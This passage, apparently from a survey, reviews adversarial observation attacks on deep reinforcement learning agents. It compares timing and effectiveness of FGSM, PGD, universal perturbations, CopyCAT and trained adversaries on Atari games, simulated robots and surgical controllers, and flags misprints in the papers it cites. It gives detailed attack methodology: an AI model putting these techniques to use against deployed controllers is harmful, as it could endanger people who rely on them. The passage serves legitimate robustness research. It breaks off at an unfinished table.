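In *ACADIA* (2022), Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues tried to get comparable strength from only 20 steps. The basic version of their attack takes a small step in a random direction and then follows the gradient. A second version adds momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients so that the search is less likely to get stuck, and a third also adapts the size of each step. *ACADIA* compares these attacks with FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard multi-step form of FGSM. The table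 gives the results on Pong for attacks that aim to cause any wrong action. RADIAL is a training method that makes agents more resistant to perturbations.

| Attack | Gradient steps | Time per state | Return, ordinary DQN | Return, RADIAL-trained DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 6 ms | −21 | +20.7 |
| PGD | 20 | 94 ms | −21 | −20.9 |
| ACADIA, basic | 20 | 82 ms | −21 | −20.9 |
| ACADIA, momentum | 20 | 126 ms | −21 | −20.9 |
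| ACADIA, momentum and adaptive steps | 20 | 138 ms | −21 | −21 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 21 ms | −21 | +20.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,000 | 716 ms | −21 | +20.85 |

The extra steps gained nothing against the ordinary victim because FGSM had already reduced its reward to the minimum. The bound here was about 0.03, three times the bound at which Tekgul and Marchal got the same result. The extra steps helped greatly against the RADIAL-trained victim, which won almost 21–0 under FGSM but lost by about the same score under every version of ACADIA.

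None of the ACADIA attacks runs within the 16 ms available on Pong. Ali and colleagues ran them on an ordinary processor because they assumed an attacker would have nothing better. Even on a graphics processor, 20 steps at 1.3 ms per gradient would still take about 26 ms. The attacks also alter the whole state, so they fail the memory condition when the victim stacks frames.

### One perturbation for the rest of the episode

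Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the repeated calculation. Consecutive frames of a game look much alike, so they reasoned that a perturbation computed from the early frames should keep working on the later ones. The adversary lets the victim play $k$ frames undisturbed, computes the FGSM gradient for each, and averages them:

$$r=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{s_i}\ell(s_i)\Big).$$

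The attacker then adds this one perturbation to every later frame. Because the perturbation exists before those frames arrive, the attacker can add it to each one before the victim stores it, and doesn't need to alter the victim's memory. Tekgul and Marchal call the attack OSFW.

The number of frames the attack needs varies by game. In variants that estimate the gradient by querying the victim, Xiao and colleagues found that ten frames were enough for a strong attack on Pong, while 160 worked better on the racing game Enduro. In a driving simulator, these variants were more effective when they used the fifth of the frames where the victim's $Q$ values varied most than when they used the fifth where they varied least. This makes sense, since the choice of action matters more in those frames. The paper includes a proof of this, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes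 for granted that a wrong action does more harm where the variance is higher.

OSFW fails on time. Tekgul and Marchal measured an online cost of 5.3 seconds for the DQN victim on Pong, 7.02 for PPO and 7.2 for A2C. The victim forms a state at every fourth frame, so they divide the cost by four times the time budget to get the number of states that go by in the meantime:

$$\frac{5.3}{4\times0.0163}\approx 81,\qquad \frac{7.02}{4\times0.0157}\approx 112,\qquad \frac{7.2}{4\times0.0157}\approx 115.$$

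The mean is a little over 102, consistent with the 102 states reported. An adversary who can't pause the game has to let the victim act on clean input in all of those states. If the victim scores once in that time, the adversary can't reduce the match's return to −21.

The attack's effect also fluctuated heavily for the A2C victim on Breakout and had a high variance for the PPO victim on Freeway. Tekgul and Marchal attribute this to differences in how the victim behaves from one episode to the next and to early frames that reveal too little about later ones. On Pong, with the DQN victim and a bound of 0.01, the average return was −20 with a standard deviation of 3, the figures that nine defeats by 21–0 and one by 21–10 would produce.

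The measured delay may be due more to the implementation than to the method. At 1.3 ms per gradient, 5.3 seconds is enough for about 4,000 gradients. Averaging over 160 frames should take about 0.2 seconds, or three missed states, so either the experimenters used thousands of frames or their code spent most of its time on something else. The adversary could also compute each gradient as its frame arrives, since it depends only on the state at that moment and the copied weights. By keeping a running total, the adversary would have the perturbation ready almost as soon as the last of the $k$ frames came in. For the simulated robots, the measured delay was only 20 ms, less than three steps of an episode that can last a thousand. A faster implementation would still leave the first $k$ frames unaltered, and it wouldn't make the attack more consistent across episodes.

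### Conflicting uses of "real-time"

Xiao and colleagues classify the sequential attack as real-time, while Tekgul and Marchal say it can't run in real time, because they define the term differently. Xiao and colleagues allow "some precomputation" as long as the attack then produces each perturbation quickly, so the work on the first $k$ frames doesn't count. Tekgul and Marchal count everything the adversary computes after the episode begins. Their definition is the relevant one for an adversary who can't pause the episode. But the sequential attack fails to meet it only by starting late, which is a milder failure than having no attack.

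The literature is just as inconsistent about whether FGSM can run in real time. Xiao and colleagues mark it as real-time in their table, but in their introduction they describe existing frame-by-frame attacks as too computationally intensive to run in real time. Hussenot and colleagues call it "not feasible in real-time" when they review earlier work, because it needs a backward pass through the network at every step. Later, when they choose it as their baseline, they count it as usable in real time compared with full optimisation, which they consider too slow to repeat at every step. The timings on Pong support the view that FGSM can run in real time, at least for networks as small as these.

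Ali and colleagues set a much looser standard, calling anything under 140 ms "a realistic time" without tying the figure to a frame rate. On Pong, 140 ms is more than eight frames, and the victim makes two decisions in that time. That delay might be short enough for a victim that acts only a few times a second.

### Larger victims and trained generators

Each gradient takes more computation when the victim's network is larger. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked surgical robot controllers that had learned by imitating a human operator rather than by reinforcement learning. Computing a PGD perturbation took about 84 to 111 ms for the smallest controller and 3 to 5 seconds for the two larger ones.

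In an informal test, nine students watched recordings and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average, because it visibly slowed the video, but took 6.3 seconds to notice a fixed perturbation.

Computation also slowed the attacks in other recent experiments. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), FGSM took about 2.3 times as much computation as the victim's own forward pass and ten-step PGD about 23 times as much, so the experimenters applied PGD only to every third frame. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes an attack on a robot planner that takes roughly half a second per frame on a graphics processor. Its last 20 steps search only among whole grey levels, so the result is a valid 8-bit image and avoids the rounding problem. The attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations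 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes about 0.2 or 5 seconds per state, depending on the type of image generator it uses.

An adversary can avoid computing gradients during play by training a second network beforehand to produce the perturbations, as Xiao and colleagues did in 2019. Each perturbation then takes one forward pass through that network. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) report times of 1.56 ms on Pong and at most 2.6 ms across six tasks. They report 5.3 ms for FGSM on Pong, but they describe FGSM as taking several gradient steps, so their version may not be the usual one-step method.

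Their generator is easily fast enough to run in real time. However, it perturbs the whole state, so against a victim that stacks frames it would need the same write access as FGSM. The reported scores also call for some caution, because the average returns on Q\*bert with and without access to the victim's network are identical to two decimal places for every attack and every victim, which separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce. Jin and colleagues also trained a generator, which took 4 to 20 ms per image, even against the controllers on which PGD had taken several seconds.

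## Perturbations computed in advance, tested on Atari games

An adversary who chooses one perturbation before the episode begins has almost nothing to compute during play, because they add the same numbers to every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found such perturbations for image classifiers. They computed each one from 10,000 photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 10 grey levels out of 255. Adding a perturbation to 50,000 new photographs changed the classifier's label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. Many different pictures ended up with the same few labels.

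Tekgul and Marchal adapted the method to game-playing agents. Frames from one game look far more alike than photographs do, which should make the adversary's task easier. They limited perturbations to a bound of 0.01, about a quarter of the bound used for photographs.

### From one recorded episode to the critical states

The adversary begins with the states from one recorded episode and a copy of the victim's network. They then discard the states in which the choice of action hardly matters. For each recorded state $s$, they turn the copy's $Q$ values into probabilities with the softmax function and calculate the variance of these probabilities across the actions. They keep the state if its variance is at least the average for the episode:

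$$\mathrm{Var}_{a}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(Q(s,a))\big]\ \ge\ \beta,\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s'\in D}\mathrm{Var}_{a}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(Q(s',a))\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded states. Suppose that in Pong one of the six actions would save the point and has a $Q$ of 0.9, while the other five would lose it and have −0.9. Softmax gives the good action a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.09, for a variance of about 0.029. When the ball is far away, the six values are nearly equal and the variance is close to zero. The rule therefore keeps the moments just before the ball arrives.

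Victims trained with PPO or A2C have no $Q$ function. Tekgul and Marchal write that the adversary copies the critic and obtains $Q$ by calculating $V(s)$ for each action, but $V$ doesn't take an action as input. They may have meant the value of the state that each action leads to, but the adversary would need a copy of the game to calculate that value.

### Building the perturbation with DeepFool

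The perturbation $r$ starts at zero. The adversary goes through the critical states one at a time and checks whether adding $r$ already changes the copied network's action. If it doesn't, they look for the smallest extra change $\Delta r$ that would change the action, add it to $r$, and clip the result to the bound. After each pass through the states, they measure the *fooling rate*, the share of states in which $r$ changes the action. They stop when this rate reaches 95%, or after a fixed number of passes.

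To find the extra change they use an algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. Let $m$ be the action the network currently prefers for an input $x$, and $l$ any other action. The gap between them is $g=Q(x,m)-Q(x,l)$, and $w=\nabla Q(x,l)-\nabla Q(x,m)$ is the direction in which $l$ catches up fastest. If $Q$ were linear, the shortest change that closes the gap would be

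$$\Delta=\frac{g}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,$$

with length $g/\|w\|_2$. DeepFool works out this length for every alternative action and moves towards the nearest one. Because a real network isn't linear, it then recalculates the gradients at the new point and repeats the step until the action changes. The original version finishes by lengthening the total change by 2%, to make sure that it crosses the boundary between the two actions. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, but on image classifiers its changes were about a fifth of the size of those from FGSM.

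DeepFool limits the length of the change, so single values can exceed $\varepsilon$. The adversary has to bring these back to the bound:

$$r_i\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{sign}(r_i+\Delta r_i)\cdot\min\big(|r_i+\Delta r_i|,\ \varepsilon\big).$$

This is the closest permitted perturbation, as the original algorithm for photographs requires. The corresponding line in Tekgul and Marchal's printed algorithm has $\mathrm{sign}(\min(|r+\Delta r|,\varepsilon))$, which would set every changed value to +1 and turn those pixels white. It must be a misprint, because the perturbations they display stay between −0.01 and +0.01.

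The procedure needs several passes because clipping undoes part of each step, and a change made for one state can spoil the effect on another. The resulting perturbation also depends on the order of the states. On photographs, different orders gave clearly different perturbations that all worked.

Like FGSM, the procedure doesn't use the reward, so only the choice of critical states helps it avoid changing actions without lowering the reward. It also fits the perturbation to an episode recorded without an attack. A Pong agent that is losing 0–15 encounters situations that a winning agent never reaches, so a fooling rate of 95% on the recording may not hold during the attack.

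### UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U)

Tekgul and Marchal tested three kinds of universal perturbation. UAP-S uses the procedure above unchanged. It adds the same perturbation to every state, with a different pattern for each of the four frames in the stack.

UAP-O uses one pattern for all four frames. At each DeepFool step, the adversary replaces the four patterns with their average, which is the closest single pattern to all of them:

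$$\Delta\tilde r=\frac{g}{4\,\|w\|_2^2}\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the part of $w$ that belongs to frame $k$. To first order, this closes a fraction $\|\sum_k w_k\|^2/(4\|w\|^2)$ of the gap. The fraction is 1 if the four parts are identical and smaller otherwise. A network that detects the ball's motion by comparing frames will tend to have weights of opposite sign on the old and new frames, and these cancel in the average. UAP-O therefore probably has to exploit parts of the network that don't depend on motion.

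OSFW(U) is a precomputed version of OSFW. The adversary averages the FGSM gradients from the recorded episode instead of the live one, without selecting critical states. It doesn't need DeepFool or a fooling rate. Like UAP-S, OSFW(U) has a separate pattern for each position in the stack.

Whether an adversary with read-only access can use UAP-S or OSFW(U) depends on how the victim stacks frames. Tekgul and Marchal describe a victim that forms a state from the latest four frames once every four frames, so no frame belongs to two states. The adversary can then cycle through the four patterns, adding each to the frame that will occupy its position. But many Atari agents, including those Hussenot and colleagues attacked, use a stack that slides forward with every new observation. Each frame then moves through all four positions with the pattern it arrived with, so the adversary would have to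 rewrite the victim's memory at every step to apply UAP-S correctly. UAP-O works with either kind of stack, so it is the safest test of a realistic adversary, even though it turned out to be weaker.

### Why a few grey levels are enough

For a roughly linear network, the most that a perturbation within the bound can shift the gap between two action values is $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, as with FGSM and the loss. Suppose that the gradient has an average size of 0.002 per input value, so that turning one pixel from black to white would move the gap by only 0.002. For a Pong state and a bound of 0.01, the total is

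$$0.01\times 28{,}224\times 0.002\approx 0.56.$$

A point in Pong is worth 1, so a shift of 0.56 would reverse the victim's choice in many states. To close a gap of 0.1, the adversary would have to change each pixel value by only 0.0018, less than half a grey level. A Walker2d state has only 17 numbers, so with the same average gradient, the bound that allows a shift of 0.56 in Pong would allow a shift of only 0.00034. This is one reason attacks on the simulated robots need looser bounds.

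A universal perturbation can't produce the full shift of 0.56 in every state, because the gradient changes from one state to the next, but a smaller shift can be enough. If all the gradient's values have the same size and the perturbation has the helpful sign on a fraction $p$ of them, the shift is $(2p-1)\times 0.56$. When $p$ is 0.6, the shift is 0.11, so the adversary can push two fifths of the pixels the wrong way and still close a gap of 0.1. The figure of 0.002 is only an illustration and real gradients are uneven, but the calculation shows why one fixed pattern can work on thousands of different frames.

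### Results on Pong, Breakout and Freeway

Tekgul and Marchal trained nine victim agents, one for each pairing of an algorithm (DQN, PPO or A2C) with one of the three games. They attacked each agent with perturbation bounds of up to 0.01 and averaged the return over ten episodes.

On Pong, UAP-S took 36 seconds to prepare for the DQN victim, 42 for PPO and 11 for A2C. OSFW(U) took 5 to 7 seconds. UAP-O took 56 seconds for A2C and 138 for both DQN and PPO. The paper gives the same mean and spread for those last two, so one entry may be a copying error. During play, adding any of these perturbations took 0.027 milliseconds, about a six-hundredth of the time budget. FGSM is also fast enough, so the greater advantage of the universal attacks is that they can work without write access to the victim's memory.

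UAP-S cut the return by more than half for all nine victims once the bound reached 0.004, which is one grey level. It was second only to FGSM in almost every pairing of game and algorithm. Random noise of the same strength did little, so the damage comes from the pattern rather than the amount of change. At a bound of 0.01, Tekgul and Marchal describe every attack as completely destroying the victim's performance, except for the PPO victim on Freeway. They report exact scores for the DQN victims on two games, including larger bounds:

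| Attack | Pong, ε = 0.01 | Pong, 0.02 | Pong, 0.05 | Freeway, ε = 0.01 | Freeway, 0.02 | Freeway, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 21 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | −20.8 | −20.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | −20.0 | −20.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, rewriting memory | −21.0 | −19.9 | −20.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

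On Pong, UAP-S and OSFW(U) reached the lowest score the rules allow in every episode at a bound of 0.01. This is direct evidence for the strongest claim about reward, at least for that victim and if the stack permits separate patterns. On Freeway at the same bound, UAP-S removed 94% of the score and UAP-O removed 88%, so "completely destroy" includes results close to, but above, the minimum.

With UAP-O at bounds of 0.02 and 0.05, the return was −20 rather than −21 in all ten matches, so the victim won one point in each. The matches were probably very similar, each with one rally that the perturbation failed to disturb.

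Loosening the bound often made UAP-S slightly less effective, as it did FGSM on Pong, but for UAP-S the stopping rule may be the reason. The procedure stops as soon as it has changed 95% of the recorded actions, even if the looser bound would allow a lower score.

Tekgul and Marchal conclude that UAP-S is the best attack overall, but the table doesn't support this. Against these two victims, OSFW(U) did at least as well at every bound, and it is simpler and quicker to prepare. Tekgul and Marchal argue for UAP-S partly on the grounds that its perturbations are fainter, because DeepFool leaves many pixels below the bound while OSFW(U) pushes nearly all of them to it. They also expect OSFW(U) to do worse when successive inputs look less alike. To check this, they ran it on an image classifier with a bound of 10 grey levels, where it changed at most 30% of the labels, compared with 78% for the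 method behind UAP-S on the same type of network. OSFW(U)'s averaging shortcut seems to work on Atari games because their frames are so repetitive, and images from a camera in a street or a hospital would be a harder test.

The exception on Freeway shows that an attack can change a victim's actions without greatly reducing its reward. Against the PPO victim, OSFW(U) altered as few as 20% to 30% of the actions in some episodes, and the average return stayed high. A wrong move in Freeway delays the chicken briefly, and the next correct move makes up for it. The adversary therefore has to mislead the victim almost continuously, whereas in Pong a few well-timed mistakes are enough. Mistakes do even more damage in Breakout, where some attacked episodes ended after only 112 steps.

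### CopyCAT and its forerunner

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin independently came up with the idea of a fixed perturbation in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* (2019), and their first results were mixed. They recorded one episode of Space Invaders, averaged the gradients over its frames, and added the resulting pattern to every frame of later episodes. They attacked DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. The attack was ineffective when they limited the change to each pixel, as Tekgul and Marchal do, even with bounds of up to 3 grey levels, or 0.012.

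The attack worked when the limit applied to the total length of the pattern instead. A pattern as long as one that changes every pixel by one grey level reduced Rainbow to the score of an agent that acts at random, and a pattern about twice that length did the same to DQN. This limit lets the adversary concentrate the changes where the gradient is consistently large. Under a limit per pixel, the method keeps only the sign of each average gradient, so a pixel that hardly matters changes as much as one that matters a great deal. The drawback is that the pattern is easier to see, because a few pixels can change by much more than one grey level.

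They also computed a fresh perturbation for the newest frame at each step, leaving the stored frames unchanged. A budget of 0.2 grey levels was then enough to reduce both victims to random play, so the constant pattern needed a budget roughly five to ten times as large. Random play still earns more than the minimum reward, because an agent that fires at random in Space Invaders hits some invaders.

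The failure under the per-pixel limit is hard to reconcile with the result for OSFW(U), which uses almost the same formula and reached −21 on Pong at 2.5 grey levels. The experiments used different games, OSFW(U) has a separate pattern for each position in the stack, and Hussenot and colleagues switched on "sticky actions", a setting that makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action regardless of the agent's choice. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but neither experiment shows which does.

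CopyCAT, which followed in 2020, replaces the single pattern with one pattern, or *mask*, for each action. The adversary collects 10,000 observations of the victim at play. For every action $a$, they then search for the mask $\delta_a$ that makes the victim most likely to choose $a$ whatever the frame shows:

$$\max_{\delta_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{o_t\in D}\Big[\log\pi\big(a\,|\,f(o_t+\delta_a,\,o_{1:t-1})\big)-\alpha\|\delta_a\|_2\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\varepsilon.$$

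Here $f$ builds the state from the new observation and the earlier ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours faint masks. The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, but that would reward strong masks, which contradicts the paper's description. The search takes many small gradient steps over the whole collection and clips the mask to the bound along the way.

During play, the adversary uses a second policy to choose which action the victim should take. It runs this policy on the current frame, then adds the mask for the chosen action to the frame before the victim receives it. Schott and colleagues describe universal attacks as needing no online computation, but CopyCAT has to run the second policy at every step. This should still take only about a millisecond for a network of ordinary size.

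Hussenot and colleagues tested CopyCAT on Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with 80 episodes for each of five DQN victims. The attack tried to make the victims act like a Rainbow agent that played better than they did, so success would raise their scores. When the perturbation bound was at least 0.04 and the attack put little weight on keeping perturbations faint, CopyCAT changed more than 99% of the victim's actions to the intended ones, and the victim scored as well as Rainbow. At a success rate of 85%, the victim scored lower than Rainbow, which suggests that even a modest share of uncontrolled actions can ruin a longer plan.

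These masks were tested under two conditions that the search didn't include. The search used clean older frames, but in play the older frames already carried their own masks. The victim also reached parts of the game missing from the recordings as it began to play like Rainbow. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that a mask moves all the game's frames at once into a region where the network picks a particular action. They found a similar effect on photographs, where a mask computed from 80 pictures made a classifier label 88% of new ones "tiger shark".

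Hussenot and colleagues also tried CopyCAT on Air Raid without access to the victim's weights. They trained four DQN agents of their own and computed 100 candidate masks per action against random mixtures of the four. To choose among them, they built test states with other masks on the three older frames, showed these to the victim, and kept the mask that most often produced the intended action. The selected masks still steered the victim, but less effectively than masks computed from its weights. They call the result preliminary, and their method requires querying the victim, which an adversary who can only watch it play can't do.

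### What control over single actions would mean for the minimum

Neither design combines planning with a direct test of low reward. Tekgul and Marchal measured low returns, but their adversary doesn't plan ahead. In CopyCAT, the second policy can plan as far ahead as its designer likes, and the masks are used to make the agent follow that plan.

An adversary who could force any action in any state could make the victim play as badly as the game allows. The adversary would train a policy to score as low as possible and use it as the target in place of Rainbow. With control of more than 99% of the victim's actions, the adversary should be able to bring its score close to the worst possible. Hussenot and colleagues mention such a policy as one possible target, but they didn't run the experiment.

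CopyCAT's extra control requires a bound of 0.04, or about 10 grey levels, which is four times the bound that brought the DQN victim in Pong down to −21. The adversary must also read every frame before altering it, while someone using UAP-O could add the same pattern to every frame without looking at the game. An adversary who only wants low scores on Pong would not need the extra control, but it could be useful in games where the victim recovers easily from random mistakes.

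### Later tests of the same idea

The attack in Korkmaz (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, needs even less preparation. It takes a single random state from one episode, computes a perturbation that changes the action there, and adds it to every state of another episode. Korkmaz limited the perturbation's total length to a level at which random noise had almost no effect. The victims were double DQN agents, a refined version of DQN. In the table, an impact of 0 means the victim kept its normal score, and 1 means it scored as badly as when it took the worst action in every state. All the perturbations here come from the elastic-net method, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

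| Game | New perturbation for every state | One perturbation, from another episode | One perturbation, from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| Road Runner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| Bank Heist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| James Bond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| Time Pilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |

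The loss was total on Pong, as in Tekgul and Marchal's experiment, but only about half the possible loss on Time Pilot. The result also depends on the attack method. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, one fixed perturbation again had an impact of 1 (total loss) on Pong, but only 0.118 on Bank Heist and 0.019 on James Bond, which is no better than noise. Success on Pong therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a universal perturbation will work on other games.

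In five of the six games, the fixed perturbation did more damage than a new one for every state. A fixed perturbation tends to push the victim towards the same action repeatedly, which can reduce its reward more than changing a larger number of actions. In James Bond, it kept the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while perturbations made for each state produced a mixture of mistakes. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the altered actions became the same action, and the victim got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it. Similarly, most of the altered photographs were given one of a few labels. Schott and colleagues call universal perturbations less effective because they aren't made for the individual observation, which is true if the aim is to change as many actions as possible.

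In half of the games, a perturbation computed for a different game did at least as much harm as one computed for the game itself. Korkmaz takes this as a sign that the agents all rely on similar fragile features of Atari images. An adversary may therefore sometimes not even need to record an episode of the right game.

Other researchers have applied the method to different kinds of victim. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) studies policies that learn by copying demonstrations, and replaces DeepFool with small gradient steps clipped to the bound. Jin and colleagues attacked surgical robot controllers with a fixed perturbation computed from the controller's entire training data, which is more than an outsider who watches one episode would have. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to agents that look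 for intrusions in computer networks.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for universal perturbations. It attacks DreamerV3, which keeps a running summary of everything it has seen, whereas a DQN has only its last four frames. The attack could change each value by up to 24 grey levels, more than nine times Tekgul and Marchal's bound of 0.01. Even so, a universal perturbation reduced the agent's return on Pong only from 21 to 18. On Crafter, a survival game, the return fell from 10.1 to 7.1.

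Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of the earlier attack. It uses gradient steps to push the agent's action probabilities away from their normal values, and it omits DeepFool and the selection of critical states. They also waited until step 200 of a 1,000-step episode before attacking. If the agent needed at most 1,000 steps to win 21–0 and scored at an even pace, it already had at least four points by then, so the lowest return still possible was about −17. The late start can't explain a return of 18. They ran five episodes per attack, and all seven averages they give for Pong are whole numbers, which would be unlikely if the five episodes had differed much.

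Wang and colleagues blame the weak result on the fixed pattern, but it seems more likely that this agent is harder to disturb or that their versions of the attacks are weak. Three of the four existing attacks that they recomputed for each frame did about as badly, with returns of 16, 17 and 19. The fourth lowered the return to 7.

Wang and colleagues' own attack combines preparation with computation during play. The adversary first collects 600 perturbations that lower the critic's estimate, each computed for a single frame, and condenses them into 32 patterns. During the episode, the adversary takes eight gradient steps per frame to find the best mixture of these patterns, then blends it with the previous mixture so that the perturbation changes smoothly. This reduced the Pong return to 3, so the agent still outscored its opponent. Wang and colleagues write that searching over 32 numbers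 instead of 12,288 pixel values makes the attack about ten times faster. However, every step still computes the gradient for all the pixels, which is normally the slowest part, and they give no time in milliseconds to compare with the frame rate.

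## Tests on simulated robots, and adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

An Atari agent picks one of a handful of joystick moves, and most attacks on it compare the values its network gives to those moves. A walking robot's policy outputs a torque for every joint, and each torque can take any value in a range, so the adversary has no list of actions to compare. A PPO victim also has no $Q$ function. For their experiments on simulated robots, Tekgul and Marchal therefore looked for perturbations that lower the critic's estimate of $V$.

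### Lowering the critic's estimate

As on Atari, the adversary records one episode and builds up a single perturbation $r$ by going through the recorded states. The attack counts as successful in state $s$ once it has lowered the estimate by more than a chosen margin $\alpha$, so that $V(s+r)+\alpha<V(s)$. Until then, the adversary uses DeepFool to look for the smallest extra change that would do it. If $V$ were linear near the input, with gradient $w$, this change would be

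$$\Delta r=-\frac{V(s+r)+\alpha-V(s)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

The test in the printed algorithm seems to be reversed. It changes $r$ further only if $V(s+r)+\alpha<V(s)$, which is when the attack has already succeeded. Because $r$ starts at zero and $\alpha$ is positive, this condition is never met, so the perturbation would stay at zero. The intended condition must be $V(s+r)+\alpha\ge V(s)$, by analogy with the Atari version, which changes $r$ only while the victim still takes its usual action.

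Tekgul and Marchal attacked pre-trained PPO agents on Walker2d and Humanoid, and plotted the average return over 50 episodes at perturbation bounds of up to 0.2. Each robot's state is a single observation, so UAP-S and UAP-O become the same attack. FGSM lowered the return most on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the universal perturbation did more damage than FGSM once the bound reached 0.12. The universal perturbation adds a constant offset, like a badly calibrated sensor, and a steady error may unbalance a walking robot more than errors that keep changing direction.

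They conclude that attacks using $V$ need a bound of at least 0.2 to work well. This was also the largest bound they tried, so the experiment doesn't show how much further the return would fall with a larger one. They report that with a bound of 0.02, a tenth of what the attack needed, the universal perturbation took 9 seconds to prepare for Walker2d and 36 for Humanoid, and adding it took less than 0.03 ms per step.

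### Why the bound had to be so large

Tekgul and Marchal's explanation is that a low $V$ doesn't necessarily lead to a bad action. The policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions. Moreover, $V(s+r)$ is the value of the situation the victim appears to be in, while the damage depends on what the victim's response does in the true state $s$. If an altered reading makes the robot appear about to topple, the critic's estimate drops, but the policy may respond with a small correction that does little harm because the robot is actually upright.

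The small number of inputs could also matter, since it leaves fewer small effects to add up.

Other attacks on the same robots help to separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested several at equal bounds in their 2021 paper on learned adversaries. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, an attack that follows the critic's gradient reduced the victim's return from 7,117 to 5,761. Random noise did slightly more damage, reducing it to 5,486. An attack that ignores the critic and changes the policy's action as much as possible reduced it to 1,836. All three attacks could alter the same 17 inputs, so the critic was a poor guide here.

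On Walker2d, the best attacks reduced the return from 4,472 to about 1,000 at a bound of 0.05. That is a quarter of the bound Tekgul and Marchal needed on what was very likely the same agent. Walker2d's small number of inputs can't explain that difference, but it may help explain why these stronger attacks still need a bound of 0.05, when a DQN agent on Pong can lose 21–0 at 0.0002. However, Humanoid has about twenty times as many inputs as Walker2d and was no easier to attack through its critic, so the number of inputs is at most part of the explanation.

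Bounds this large also make a drop in return weaker evidence of a clever attack, because random noise alone can cause one. Random noise at a bound of 0.05 cut the return on Walker2d by a third, whereas noise of the permitted strength had almost no effect on Atari.

### Training a network to attack

An optimal adversary exists for any fixed victim, and finding it is a reinforcement learning problem. Zhang and colleagues approximated the optimal adversary by training a second network, a method later known as SA-RL. At each step, this network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation with one number per input. The adversary clips the perturbation to the bound and passes the altered state to the victim. The victim acts, and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. PPO adjusts the adversary's weights to make more damaging perturbations more likely. The adversary needs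 to run the victim, but doesn't need its weights or gradients.

Xiao and colleagues had trained an attacking network two years earlier. Its output has the form $\varepsilon\tanh(\cdot)$, so it can't exceed the bound. For a DQN victim, they adjusted the network until the victim's $Q$ estimates on altered inputs matched the negated rewards. This method has a similar weakness to lowering $V$, because a low estimate from the victim's network doesn't guarantee a low return. SA-RL avoids the problem by training a separate value network for the adversary.

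SA-RL has to learn every number in the perturbation, which is manageable for a robot with 17 inputs but very hard for a stack of Pong frames. Sun and colleagues made the problem smaller with a method called PA-AD. An altered input harms the victim only through the action it produces, so a trained network called the *director* first chooses how the victim's behaviour should change, and a gradient calculation called the *actor* then finds an input that causes the change.

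For a DQN victim, the director simply names an action $\hat a$. The actor then looks for the permitted input that favours this action most strongly over its nearest rival:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a|\hat s)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a|\hat s)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the victim's $Q$ values converted to probabilities by softmax. If the victim samples from its action probabilities, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift them, such as towards "down" and away from "up", and the actor shifts them as far that way as the bound allows. For a robot, the director picks a set of torques and the actor brings the policy's output as close to them as it can.

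Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal adversary always pushes the policy as far as possible in some direction. A director that chooses only directions can therefore still form an optimal adversary, provided it chooses optimally and its actor is perfect. In their experiments on ordinary victims, the actor takes a single FGSM step, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Hussenot and colleagues suggested using CopyCAT to make a victim follow a policy that aims for the lowest possible score, but they didn't run the experiment. PA-AD comes close to it. Sun and colleagues picked target actions at random and, using 100 gradient steps at a bound of 0.005, made a DQN agent playing Pong take them every time. The same procedure made an image classifier of similar design give a chosen wrong label only 15% of the time. They attribute the difference to training, which pushes a classifier to separate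 the right label from the others but doesn't push a DQN's action values apart.

### Results on the robots

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, with every attack on a robot limited to the same bound. The Hopper robot has one leg and Ant has four. Robust Sarsa trains a new, more stable $Q$ function for the victim and steers the victim towards actions with low values in the true state.

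| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic's gradient | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
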